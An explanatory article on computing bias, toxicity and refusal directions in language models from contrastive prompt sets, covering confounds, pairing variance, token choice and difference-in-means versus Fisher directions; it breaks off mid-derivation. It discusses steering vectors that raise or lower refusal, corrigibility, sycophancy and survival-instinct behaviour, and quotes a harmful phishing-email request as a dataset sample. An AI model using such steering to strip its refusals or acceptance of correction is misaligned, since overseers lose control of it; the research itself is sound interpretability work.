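# Finding Bias, Toxicity and Refusal Directions in Language Models with Contrastive Prompt Sets

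## What is a feature direction, and why compare two sets of prompts to find one?

A feature direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers that researchers take to represent a concept, such as toxicity or refusing a request. Researchers usually find one by running the model on contrastive prompt sets, which are two sets of input texts (prompts), one with the concept and one without it. They then look for the direction along which the internal numbers differ most between the two sets. Next, they change the internal numbers along that direction while the model runs and check whether its output changes. The technique needs no retraining, and people use it both to study models and to alter them.

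### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. After any layer, the vector therefore equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Its value after the last layer determines the model's probabilities for the next token.

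An activation is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026). The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation (*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, 2026), so a prompt of a hundred tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

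There is little reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to stand for toxicity. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and the layers' weights to match, would not change the model's behaviour at all. To that extent, the individual coordinates are an arbitrary result of training. A direction is a particular weighted combination of all the coordinates, and it rotates with the space, so it is a better candidate for representing a concept.

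### Measuring and editing along a direction

Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Take an activation $a = (2, 1, 2)$ and a direction $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

$$a \cdot u = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0 = 2$$

Because $u$ has length 1, this number is also the projection of $a$ on $u$, which is how far the activation extends in that direction. If $u$ represents a concept, researchers interpret the projection as the amount of that concept present.

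Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. Here $a$ has length 3, so the cosine is $2/3$, or about 0.67. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a value of 0.3 is far from what chance would produce.

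We can use a direction to edit an activation in two ways. Activation addition adds a multiple of the direction. For example, adding $3u$ gives $a + 3u = (3.8, 3.4, 2)$ and raises the projection from 2 to 5. Projection removal subtracts the activation's component along the direction. Subtracting $2u$ gives $a - 2u = (0.8, -0.6, 2)$, which reduces the projection to zero and leaves the part of $a$ perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. A steering vector is a direction scaled to a chosen length so that it can be added to an activation.

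### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Many cases support the weak version, but it is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that doesn't correspond to a direction can be treated as an exception.

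Lee and colleagues conclude that the question only makes sense for a specific concept, model, layer and body of text. They describe a 2023 experiment in which the choice of concept greatly affected the result. It used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations to tell whether a concept is present, on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Both pairs of labels described the same board, so a researcher who had tried only the first pair might well have decided that the model had no linear representation of the board.

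Most work on steering takes the hypothesis as a working assumption, then looks for a direction and tests how well it works. This seems sensible, but a probe can recover information that the later layers never use, so a concept that can be read from the activations need not affect the output. The word "linear" also covers more than one claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a displacement, which is added to an activation, from a readout, which is the set of weights a probe applies to it. Both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates of the space change, so the best direction for detecting a concept is not guaranteed to be the best one for steering with it.

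### Why one prompt reveals little

Suppose a researcher feeds a model one toxic comment about football and records an activation vector. The vector reflects the toxicity, but also the football, the English language, the length of the comment and the full stop at the end. The researcher can't tell from this vector alone which part reflects which property.

Averaging over many toxic comments gets rid of the football. It does not get rid of what all the comments have in common, and this turns out to be large. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation as

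$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the concept's vector, $\alpha_i$ the strength of the concept in text $i$, $v_i$ whatever is peculiar to that text, and $b$ an offset that every activation shares regardless of content. If the peculiarities are independent and centred on zero, the average over many texts approaches $\alpha f + b$, with $\alpha$ now the average strength. The offset survives in full.

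They checked this on GPT-2 XL with fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories. They averaged the activations for each genre and listed the vocabulary words whose vectors had the largest dot products with the average. The top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average activation over general text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list contained "victorious" and "triumph".

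Subtracting the average for general text removes only what all text shares. Subtracting the average for a second set that matches the first in everything but the concept also removes the effects of topic, format and length. In the notation above, the difference between the two averages tends towards $(\alpha^+ - \alpha^-)f$, where the plus and minus mark the sets with and without the concept. Any other difference between the sets is a confound, and subtraction doesn't remove it. If the toxic comments are also shorter than the harmless ones, for example, the direction will reflect length as well as toxicity. The quality of a direction therefore depends heavily on keeping confounds out of the sets.

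### The three stages, with an example

The method is to build the prompt sets, compute a direction and test it by intervention. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model's guesses about a person's job depend on the person's gender.

1. **Building the sets.** The researcher writes sentences such as "My sister works at the hospital as a" and "My brother works at the hospital as a". Two texts that differ only in the concept form a matched pair.
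2. **Computing a direction.** The researcher records the activation at the final word of each sentence, at some chosen layer, and subtracts the average for the "brother" sentences from the average for the "sister" sentences. This is the difference in means, the simplest of several recipes.
3. **Testing it.** The researcher takes a new sentence, "My neighbour works at the hospital as a", adds the vector while the model runs, and compares the probabilities of "nurse" and "doctor" before and after.

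If "nurse" becomes more likely relative to "doctor", that is evidence that the direction affects the model's guesses about jobs. If their relative likelihood doesn't change, the direction may play no part in those guesses, even if it separates the two sets of prompts perfectly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, similarly describes a field in which researchers identify a representation and then steer it, partly to check that they identified it correctly.

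### Refusal, toxicity and social bias

The direction in the example represents gender. Any bias lies in the link between gender and job, not in the direction itself. Refusal, toxicity and social bias are different kinds of things, which affects what a pair of prompt sets can capture.

Refusal is a model behavior. The model either declines a request or complies with it, so a single answer is usually enough to tell whether it refused.

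Toxicity is a property of text, whoever wrote it. Toxic text includes insults, threats and hateful language, and researchers normally measure toxicity with a separate classifier. Jorgensen and colleagues, for example, scored their model's output with a classifier trained on labelled online comments. Such a score can miss the context. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the sentence "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking", which is arguably not insulting even though it contains an insulting word. A model can also give a civil answer to toxic text, so a direction computed from toxic prompts may track the toxicity of the input and have little to do with the model's tendency to produce toxic text.

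Social bias is a tendency to treat people differently according to gender, race, religion or another group. It shows only across many answers, as when a model calls nearly every nurse "she" and nearly every surgeon "he". Calling one nurse "she" is not wrong. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, make the same point about word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. They write that bias is suggested when "nurse" lies at unequal distances from "woman" and "man", not merely when it lies close to "woman", since it is fairly close to "man" as well. Their measure averages the absolute cosine similarity between each word in a list and a gender direction. For 327 occupations, the average was 0.08.

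Comparing prompts that contain a concept with prompts that don't suits refusal and toxicity fairly naturally, but it fits bias awkwardly, because bias is a tendency in the model's answers and no single prompt contains a tendency. Researchers have to use a stand-in, such as sentences about different groups, or stereotyped statements compared with counter-stereotyped ones. The resulting direction represents the group or the stereotyped content. Finding out whether it is related to the model's tendency requires a count over many answers.

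### From word vectors to contrastive activation addition

The idea is older than today's language models. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word vectors of 300 numbers, learned from Google News articles. In these vectors, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", but also "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". A single pair of words does not isolate gender reliably because words have other meanings; "man" is also an exclamation and a verb. So they took ten pairs, including "she" and "he" and "Mary" and "John", and found the principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. It accounted for most of the total variation, whereas ten random vectors have no such dominant direction. To reduce the bias, they subtracted from each gender-neutral word's vector its component along the gender direction. This is projection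 removal applied to word vectors. When they projected occupation words onto the simpler "she" minus "he" direction, the positions correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

A fixed word vector cannot reflect the sentence around the word. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead applied vector arithmetic to the activations of a running model. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result while the model processed a new prompt. The unmodified model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but after the vector was added it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2 XL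 at the most effective layer raised the share of outputs with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

A single pair of prompts gives a poor estimate of a direction, because every incidental difference between the two prompts goes into the vector. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) typically used between 5 and 128 examples. They put each text into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of some concept in it, paired up the resulting activations, and took the principal component of the differences as the direction. They also distinguished reading a representation from controlling it, arguing that an accurate reading establishes only a correlation and that causal claims require manipulating the activations.

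*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; listed under Rimsky in older citations) uses many closely matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, where one letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference in the model's activations at that letter. Averaging over hundreds of varied pairs reduces the noise left by any single pair, and the effect of the shared question cancels within each pair.

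They tried this on seven behaviours, including refusal, in chat models that had already had safety training, and the results were uneven. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the matching answer an average probability of 0.57 without the vector, 0.83 with it added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector slightly reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase.

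## How are the two prompt sets built so that only the concept differs?

It is hard to keep confounds out of the two prompt sets. Wang, Cowley and colleagues note in *AutoLexSteer* (2026) that the sets often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and task framing as well as in the concept. Researchers mostly use four formats, each of which leaves different confounds.

### Four formats

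A minimal sentence pair changes a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) gives the example "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". A language model supplied 100 subjects for each concept, and each subject went into the same template twice, once with each word. The two sentences in a pair have the same grammar and topic and almost the same length. The weakness is that they also differ in the words "happy" and "sad" themselves, and mentioning happiness differs from replying cheerfully.

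*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) also changes one word, but the word is in an instruction. One prompt begins "You are honest" and the other "You are dishonest", and both continue with the same question, such as what the capital of France is. According to Clark, the two prompts' activations at the last token overlap by about 95%.

The second format, which Panickssery and colleagues used, is a question with two answer options. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for short-sightedness. The model can (A) take a quiz in a week and earn $2 for a correct answer, or (B) take it now and earn $1. The positive text ends in "(B)", the negative text ends in "(A)", and the researcher reads the activation at the letter.

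That keeps the comparison closely controlled, but models rarely answer real users with a single letter. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions about images, describes the trade-off. If two full written answers are appended to the same question, they also differ in length and wording. Using letters avoids this, but the resulting vector then has to work on free text despite coming from multiple-choice answers.

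In the third format, the model writes both texts under two opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. For sycophancy, Hundia and colleagues used one system prompt telling the model always to agree with the user and another telling it always to put honesty and accuracy first. In both cases, the user gave the same opinion that people who take vitamins don't need exercise. The model agreed warmly under the first prompt and politely corrected the user under the second. For two of their three ways of reading activations, the researchers then deleted the system prompts and ran the model again on the message and each reply, so that the comparison did not include the instructions themselves.

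The instructions should match as closely as the sentences in a minimal pair. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave the model a role and a specific failure to account for, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in the closing instruction, which told the model either to report the failure truthfully or to deflect.

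Even then, the researcher doesn't control what the model writes. In Hundia and colleagues' short-sightedness example, the positive reply begins "Gimme that dollar now!" and talks about living in the moment, while the negative reply plainly states that the model will take the two dollars next week. If many pairs look like this one, the direction will also encode a good deal of slang and excitement.

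The fourth format compares two unpaired collections of texts. The standard case is refusal. According to Hundia and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues' 2024 work contrasts harmful with harmless instructions. A harmful instruction might be "Write a convincing email that tricks someone into revealing their password", and a harmless one "Suggest three uses for stale bread". Large sets are easy to assemble because nobody has to write a partner for each text. But these two instructions also differ in topic, length and vocabulary, and instructions from different datasets may differ in punctuation and style too.

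Paired prompts can still differ in more than the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a formality pair made up of a request for a professional email summarizing quarterly performance and the prompt "Text a friend about how the quarter went." These also differ in the medium, the reader and probably the length of the reply. A direction computed from many such pairs could capture the difference between emails and text messages instead of formality.

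### Why automatic editing often failed

Hundia and colleagues first tried to get written replies with fewer resources. They took the model's ordinary reply as the negative text and had a second language model edit it into a positive one. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, builds its data this way. Editing should keep the two texts close in length and wording, which the other free-text method fails to do.

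Using the model's ordinary reply as the negative text assumes, however, that the reply doesn't already show the behaviour. This is reasonable for a narrow concept that an editor can insert, such as mentions of a landmark, but an ordinary reply may already be sycophantic or short-sighted. More often, the reply took no position. When asked whether it would prefer one chocolate cake today or two in two days, the model said that it could not eat cake and added that people often prefer immediate gratification. The edited version kept the disclaimer and said that one cake today sounded more tempting. So the positive text was mildly short-sighted, and the negative text hinted at the same preference instead of choosing to wait.

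For survival instinct, both texts opened with nearly the same disclaimers about being a language model, and neither clearly accepted or rejected being switched off. Hundia and colleagues give examples rather than a failure rate, but they report that pairs from the two ends of the scale produced better steering vectors. Two texts can be matched so closely that even the concept barely differs, so a pair also needs a clear difference in the concept.

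### What pairing does and does not change

Suppose there are $n$ pairs, and pair $i$ gives the activations $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^-$$

The left side is the mean of the pair differences and the right side is the difference of the set means. They are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter. Shuffling the negative texts so that every positive text had the wrong partner would therefore leave the vector unchanged. Wang and colleagues note the equality but still compute the differences pair by pair so they can inspect the quality of each pair. The equality doesn't extend to methods that process each difference before averaging, for example by scaling it to length 1, or to the principal component of the differences, which Zou and colleagues used.

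Pairing changes which texts get into the sets. If 12 of the positive texts are about hospitals, 12 of the negative texts are too. Two sets sampled separately would have the same mix of topics only on average, and any chance imbalance would become part of the vector.

The size of this benefit follows from a standard formula. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the projections of a positive and a negative activation on some fixed direction. If the pairs are independent of one another, the variance of the estimated difference is

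$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(X^+) + \mathrm{Var}(X^-) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X^+, X^-)\right]$$

If the texts are chosen independently, the covariance is zero and the last term disappears. Pairing therefore lowers the variance by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X^+, X^-)/n$. This result applies beyond language models. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) derives it for comparing two systems on the same test items, and *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives it for simulations that share random seeds.

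Matched texts share most of their words, so their projections should be positively correlated. If both variances equal $\sigma^2$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the expression becomes $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. When $\rho = 0.9$, this is a tenth of the unpaired variance, so 50 matched pairs give as precise an estimate as 500 independently chosen texts in each set. A negative correlation would make the paired estimate less precise than the unpaired one, but two nearly identical prompts seem unlikely to produce one.

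None of this helps when a confound differs between the two prompts in the same way in every pair. Adding pairs then only makes the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

### The usual confounds

| Confound | How it gets in | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Toxic comments are shorter than harmless ones | Match lengths within each pair and discard pairs that differ by more than a few tokens |
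| Topic | Most of the positive texts are about politics | Keep each pair on one topic, or take equal numbers of texts per topic |
| Syntax | One set contains questions and the other statements | Use the same templates for both sets |
| Answer letter | The behaviour is option A more often than option B | Give it each letter in exactly half the questions |
| Source dataset | Harmful prompts come from one collection and harmless ones from another | Take both kinds from each source, and add hard negatives |
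| Prompt style | One set is chatty and the other formal | Write both in the same register, or vary the register equally in both |
| Leaked words | Positive texts name the concept | Filter out the word, its variants and its near-synonyms |

An uneven mix of topics can skew the computed direction. In an experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the direction shifted towards a group of topics that made up about 90% of a set's examples.

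Braun compared seven types of prompt for the same behaviour and found that they gave vectors pointing in different directions, although the vectors steered about equally well. At least some of what each vector contains must therefore come from the prompt's format.

For answer letters, the arithmetic shows how much balance is needed. If the behaviour is option A in a fraction $p$ of the questions, the average difference contains the difference between the activations for "A" and "B" multiplied by

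$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

At $p = 0.5$ the letter difference cancels out, and at $p = 0.6$ a fifth of it remains. Tossing a coin for each of 50 questions typically leaves about 14% of it, in either direction, so it is better to fix the split at exactly half. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, balanced A against B, and also Yes against No where those were the options, though the letter still affected how well steering worked on individual questions.

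A hard negative is a text that seems to contain the concept but doesn't. "How do I kill a frozen program?" is a hard negative for harmful requests, and Braun's sentence about being called an idiot as a joke would be one for toxicity. Without hard negatives, a direction for harmfulness could mostly detect violent words. They are especially useful with unpaired sets, where prompts have no partners with similar wording to cancel out the effect of vocabulary.

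Wang and colleagues automated much of the filtering. Their task was to steer a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank", using lists of clues that suggest each word without naming it. Both lists contain clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", alongside clues that fit only one, such as "teller" or "bonds". From 500 candidate pairs of lists, the procedure drops those in which

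- a clue is either word, a variant of it or a near-synonym;
- a clue is too generic to suggest anything, such as "thing" or "place";
- the two lists differ in length by more than two tokens.

A language model then checks the remaining lists for problems such as clues that fit the wrong word. The researchers also train a linear probe to tell the positive lists from the negative ones by their activations, and drop lists that it can't separate well. Finally, they merge near-duplicates, which leaves about 130 of the 500 pairs. The probe is the most questionable of these filters because a pair that differs in some irrelevant way will pass it easily.

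Some confounds come from the model's behaviour rather than the texts. They can arise when a researcher compares cases a model gets right with cases it gets wrong. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, success almost always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment", so the difference between success and failure was largely the difference between the two labels. Suggested remedies include balancing successes and failures within each class and swapping the labels in the template.

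Answer letters have a similar problem. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, on a safety benchmark and on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social bias, the difference between the two answers' activations grows with the strength of the model's preference between them. Questions on which the model has a strong preference therefore contribute more to the average difference. Scaling each difference to the same length barely changed the direction, so this unequal weighting seems less worrying than the possibility that the vector represents which answer the model favours. A sensible precaution is to include both questions on which the model favours the labelled answer and questions on which it favours the other one.

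### Which token to read

The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the two texts in a pair have identical activations before the first word that differs. The researcher therefore has to read the activations at that word or later.

Reading activations at the word itself also captures which word it is, as with "happy" and "sad" above, so a later token that both texts share is usually a better choice. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) put each prompt into two versions of a template, one with a behaviour expressed and one with it suppressed, and read activations at the prompt's final token. Clark's reason for reading there is that if the honest and dishonest prompts would lead to different replies, something in the activations where the reply begins must reflect which reply is coming. Clark adds that this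 may not be all the relevant information, since later tokens can also draw on what the model computed at earlier ones.

There are more options with written replies. Hundia and colleagues compared three of them on five behaviours and three models. They scored the steered replies from 0 to 1 for the behaviour, and the comparison below uses the best layer for each combination.

| Where they read the activation | Average score over the 15 combinations |
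|---|---|
| Last prompt token, before the reply begins | 0.95 |
| Average over all tokens of the reply | 0.89 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 |

Without steering, the average score was about 0.35. The last token of the reply did worst, perhaps because it is often a full stop or a closing pleasantry. The last prompt token and the average over the reply gave similar scores overall, but for survival instinct on Qwen3.5-9B, the last prompt token scored 0.99 and the average over the reply scored 0.45.

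The high scores for the last prompt token need careful interpretation because the researchers had to leave the opposed system prompts in place to read at that position, so the two texts differed openly in their instructions. The gap between the sets, relative to the spread within them, was several times larger than at the other two positions. Some of that gap probably reflects the wording of the instructions, but the steering results show that the direction contained much more than wording.

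### How many pairs, and how to split them

Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs per behaviour, and Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 200 pairs per personality trait in *Persona Non Grata*. Hundia and colleagues used 300 multiple-choice questions or 128 pairs of written replies, and Clark used 800 short templated pairs.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger prompt sets improve steering. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered reasoning models that had lost some of their weights to compression and often failed to finish their answers. For one model on a set of coding problems, steering raised the share of finished answers from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%, with little difference between vectors computed from 50 samples per class, 100 or the full set. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that larger sets gave better steering and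 tolerated higher steering strengths, even though the raw distance between the two averages shrank as the sets grew. It recommends collecting more examples rather than searching for maximally different ones.

The answers may differ because, by the variance formula, loosely matched pairs need many more examples than tightly matched ones. Fifty seems a reasonable minimum for tightly matched pairs. Hundia and colleagues' problem with edited replies was that many pairs hardly contrasted at all, which doesn't contradict the advice against seeking extreme examples.

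Researchers normally split the data into a training set to compute the direction, a validation set to choose settings such as the layer, and a test set for the final result. Tan and colleagues split each dataset 40-10-50, and Hundia and colleagues used 128, 32 and 32 pairs of written replies. Both halves of a pair belong in the same set, since otherwise the test set contains near-copies of the training texts.

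How the researcher splits the prompts into training and test sets matters more than the proportions. If "a chef is happy" is in the training set and "a coach is happy" is in the test set, the test prompt is barely new, and a direction that tracks the word "happy" or the template's lack of punctuation will get a perfect score. It is safer to hold out whole templates, along with the words that carry the concept. The test set could then include "Maria could not stop smiling", for example.

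Wang and colleagues did something similar with whole words. They built vectors towards "bank" from five words, including "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage", and kept others, such as "vault" and "depository", for testing. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses 50 separate test prompts, some of which change the topic or the genre.

### A rule for screening prompt sets

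A researcher can also screen prompts by how steering changes the model's replies to them. To learn how steering one behaviour affects others, Ong and colleagues steered models towards each of 67 behaviours and had another language model score the replies for all 67. They needed test prompts that gave a behaviour a chance to appear without requesting it, such as a refusal prompt that "makes refusal a live option."

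They admitted a prompt set only if it passed two checks in a trial run. Steering a behaviour had to change that behaviour's own score, and this change had to be at least 1.5 times the largest change in any other behaviour:

$$\text{change in the steered behaviour} \geq 1.5 \times \text{largest change in any other behaviour}$$

If steering towards empathy raised the empathy score by 0.9 points and the next largest change was 0.5, the ratio would be 1.8 and the set would pass. If the next largest change was 0.7, the ratio would be about 1.3 and the set would fail.

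Ong and colleagues applied the rule to the prompts used for measuring, not to the pairs from which they computed the directions. The same idea could still expose a bad contrast. If a supposed empathy direction mostly makes replies longer, scores for detail and explanation should also rise, and the ratio will fall. But this can only catch confounds that someone has thought to score. The rule also favours prompt sets on which steering looks precise, so it may underestimate side effects. Even with the rule in place, a third to a half of the behaviour pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect.

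### Repairing a flawed bias set

Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction for gender stereotypes about jobs and starts by comparing opinionated forum posts with sentences from the news. This comparison has a problem that can be fixed in two steps.

| Version | Stereotyped set | Comparison set | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Honestly, women just make better nurses, they're so caring!" | "The hospital opened a new wing in March." | Gender, opinion, tone, length, source |
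| First repair | "The nurse said that she was tired." | "The nurse said that he was tired." | Gender |
| Second repair | The same, plus "The surgeon said that he was tired." | The same, plus "The surgeon said that she was tired." | How predictable the sentence is |

The original sets also differ in topic, tone, length and source, so a direction computed from them could reflect any of these. The first fix removes those differences by putting both sentences in the same template. But every stereotyped sentence now contains "she" and every comparison sentence contains "he", so the resulting direction represents gender rather than stereotyping.

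The second repair adds a job with the opposite stereotype. Each set now contains "nurse", "surgeon", "she" and "he" equally often. To see what this achieves, let $g$ be $+1$ for "she" and $-1$ for "he", and let $j$ be $+1$ for a job stereotyped as female and $-1$ for one stereotyped as male. Suppose the activation at the final full stop is

$$a = b + gG + jJ + gjS$$

where $b$ is common to all the sentences, $G$ is the effect of the pronoun, $J$ the effect of the job and $S$ the effect of their fitting the stereotype. The product $gj$ is $+1$ for both stereotyped sentences and $-1$ for both comparison sentences. Averaging gives $b + S$ for the first set and $b - S$ for the second, because the pronoun and job effects cancel within each set. The difference is $2S$.

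In practice the researcher would use many jobs and sentence frames. For example, ten jobs of each kind in ten frames make 200 matched pairs. Holding out three frames and two jobs of each kind leaves 112 pairs for training and 12 test pairs in which both the frame and the job are new.

A remaining confound is that sentences that fit a stereotype are also more common in the text that models learn from, so $S$ may partly represent how predictable a sentence is. The researcher can check by building a second contrast with no social content, such as "The baker sold the bread" and "The baker sold the tyres", and computing its direction at the same layer. If the two directions have a high cosine similarity, $S$ at least partly represents predictability.

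## How is a direction computed by maximising the distance between the two sets?

Once the prompt sets exist, the researcher has two clouds of activations and has to choose a direction. Most methods start from the same idea. Projecting every activation onto a candidate unit vector $u$ turns each set into a list of single numbers. The researcher measures how far apart the two lists are and picks the $u$ that puts them furthest apart:

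$$u^* = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} D\big(\{u \cdot a_i^+\}, \{u \cdot a_j^-\}\big)$$

The methods differ mainly in $D$, the measure of distance. Most of what follows uses two quantities. The first is the mean difference $\Delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the two sets. The second is the within-set covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which measures how activations vary around their own set's mean, averaged over the two sets. After projection onto $u$, the means are $u \cdot \Delta$ apart and the within-set variance is $u^\top \Sigma u$. The spread is the square root of this variance.

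### The gap between the means

The simplest distance is the gap $u \cdot \Delta$ itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches that limit only when they point the same way:

$$u \cdot \Delta \leq \|u\|\,\|\Delta\| = \|\Delta\|$$

The best unit vector is therefore $\Delta / \|\Delta\|$, the difference in means scaled to length 1. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) also uses the original length, $\|\Delta\|$, because it is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions.

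Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, reach the same vector from another starting point. They look for the vector $v$ that, when added to each negative activation, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner. Setting the derivative of the average squared error to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a^+ - a^- - v\big] = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \Delta$$

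This determines both the length and the direction of the vector. The result is called the optimal steering vector, but it is optimal only for that error. The proof does not cover how the model behaves after the vector is added.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, write that the difference in means "maximally separates the two classes". This common description is true of the gap between the averages, but the direction may not minimise the overlap between the sets, because the calculation does not use $\Sigma$.

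The calculation works well with little data. Braun computed vectors for 36 behaviours from subsets of a 500-pair set and compared them with the vectors from the full set. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The overlap between each subset and the full set slightly inflates these similarities.

### The gap relative to the spread

A wide gap doesn't help to tell the sets apart if the texts within each set vary even more widely. The Fisher direction maximises the gap divided by the spread:

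$$J(u) = \frac{u \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}}$$

To solve this, multiply every activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This step, called whitening, makes the within-set spread equal to 1 in every direction. The ratio is then just the gap, so Cauchy–Schwarz applies again, and the best direction in the new coordinates is the new mean difference, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta$. Translating it back to the original coordinates multiplies it by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ once more:

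$$u \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

A two-dimensional example shows how much this can change. Suppose that

$$\Delta = (2, 1), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Along the first coordinate, the means are 2 apart and the spread is 2. Along the second, the means are 1 apart and the spread is 0.5.

The difference in means, $\Delta$, has length $\sqrt{5}$, so its unit vector is $(0.894, 0.447)$. Along this direction, the gap is $2 \times 0.894 + 1 \times 0.447 = 2.24$ and the spread is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2} = 1.80$. Dividing each entry of $\Delta$ by the matching variance gives the Fisher direction, $(2/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)$, which is $(0.124, 0.992)$ when scaled to length 1.

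| Direction | Unit vector | Gap | Spread | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (0.894, 0.447) | 2.24 | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| Fisher | (0.124, 0.992) | 1.24 | 0.55 | 2.24 |

2.24 and 1.24 change places only because of the numbers in this example. The cosine between the two directions is 0.55, an angle of about 56 degrees. Along the Fisher direction, the gap between the means is nearly half smaller, but most of the noisy first coordinate is left out. If the projections follow normal distributions, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 73% of texts correctly along the difference in means and 87% along the Fisher direction. Braun uses the same ratio, called the discriminability index, to measure how well a direction separates two sets.

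It would be wrong to conclude that one of these vectors is a poor estimate of the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use an identity that links them. Let $\Sigma_h$ be the covariance of all the activations together, including the difference between the sets, and let $\pi$ be the share of texts in the positive set. Then

$$\Sigma_h \Sigma^{-1}\Delta = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\big)\,\Delta$$

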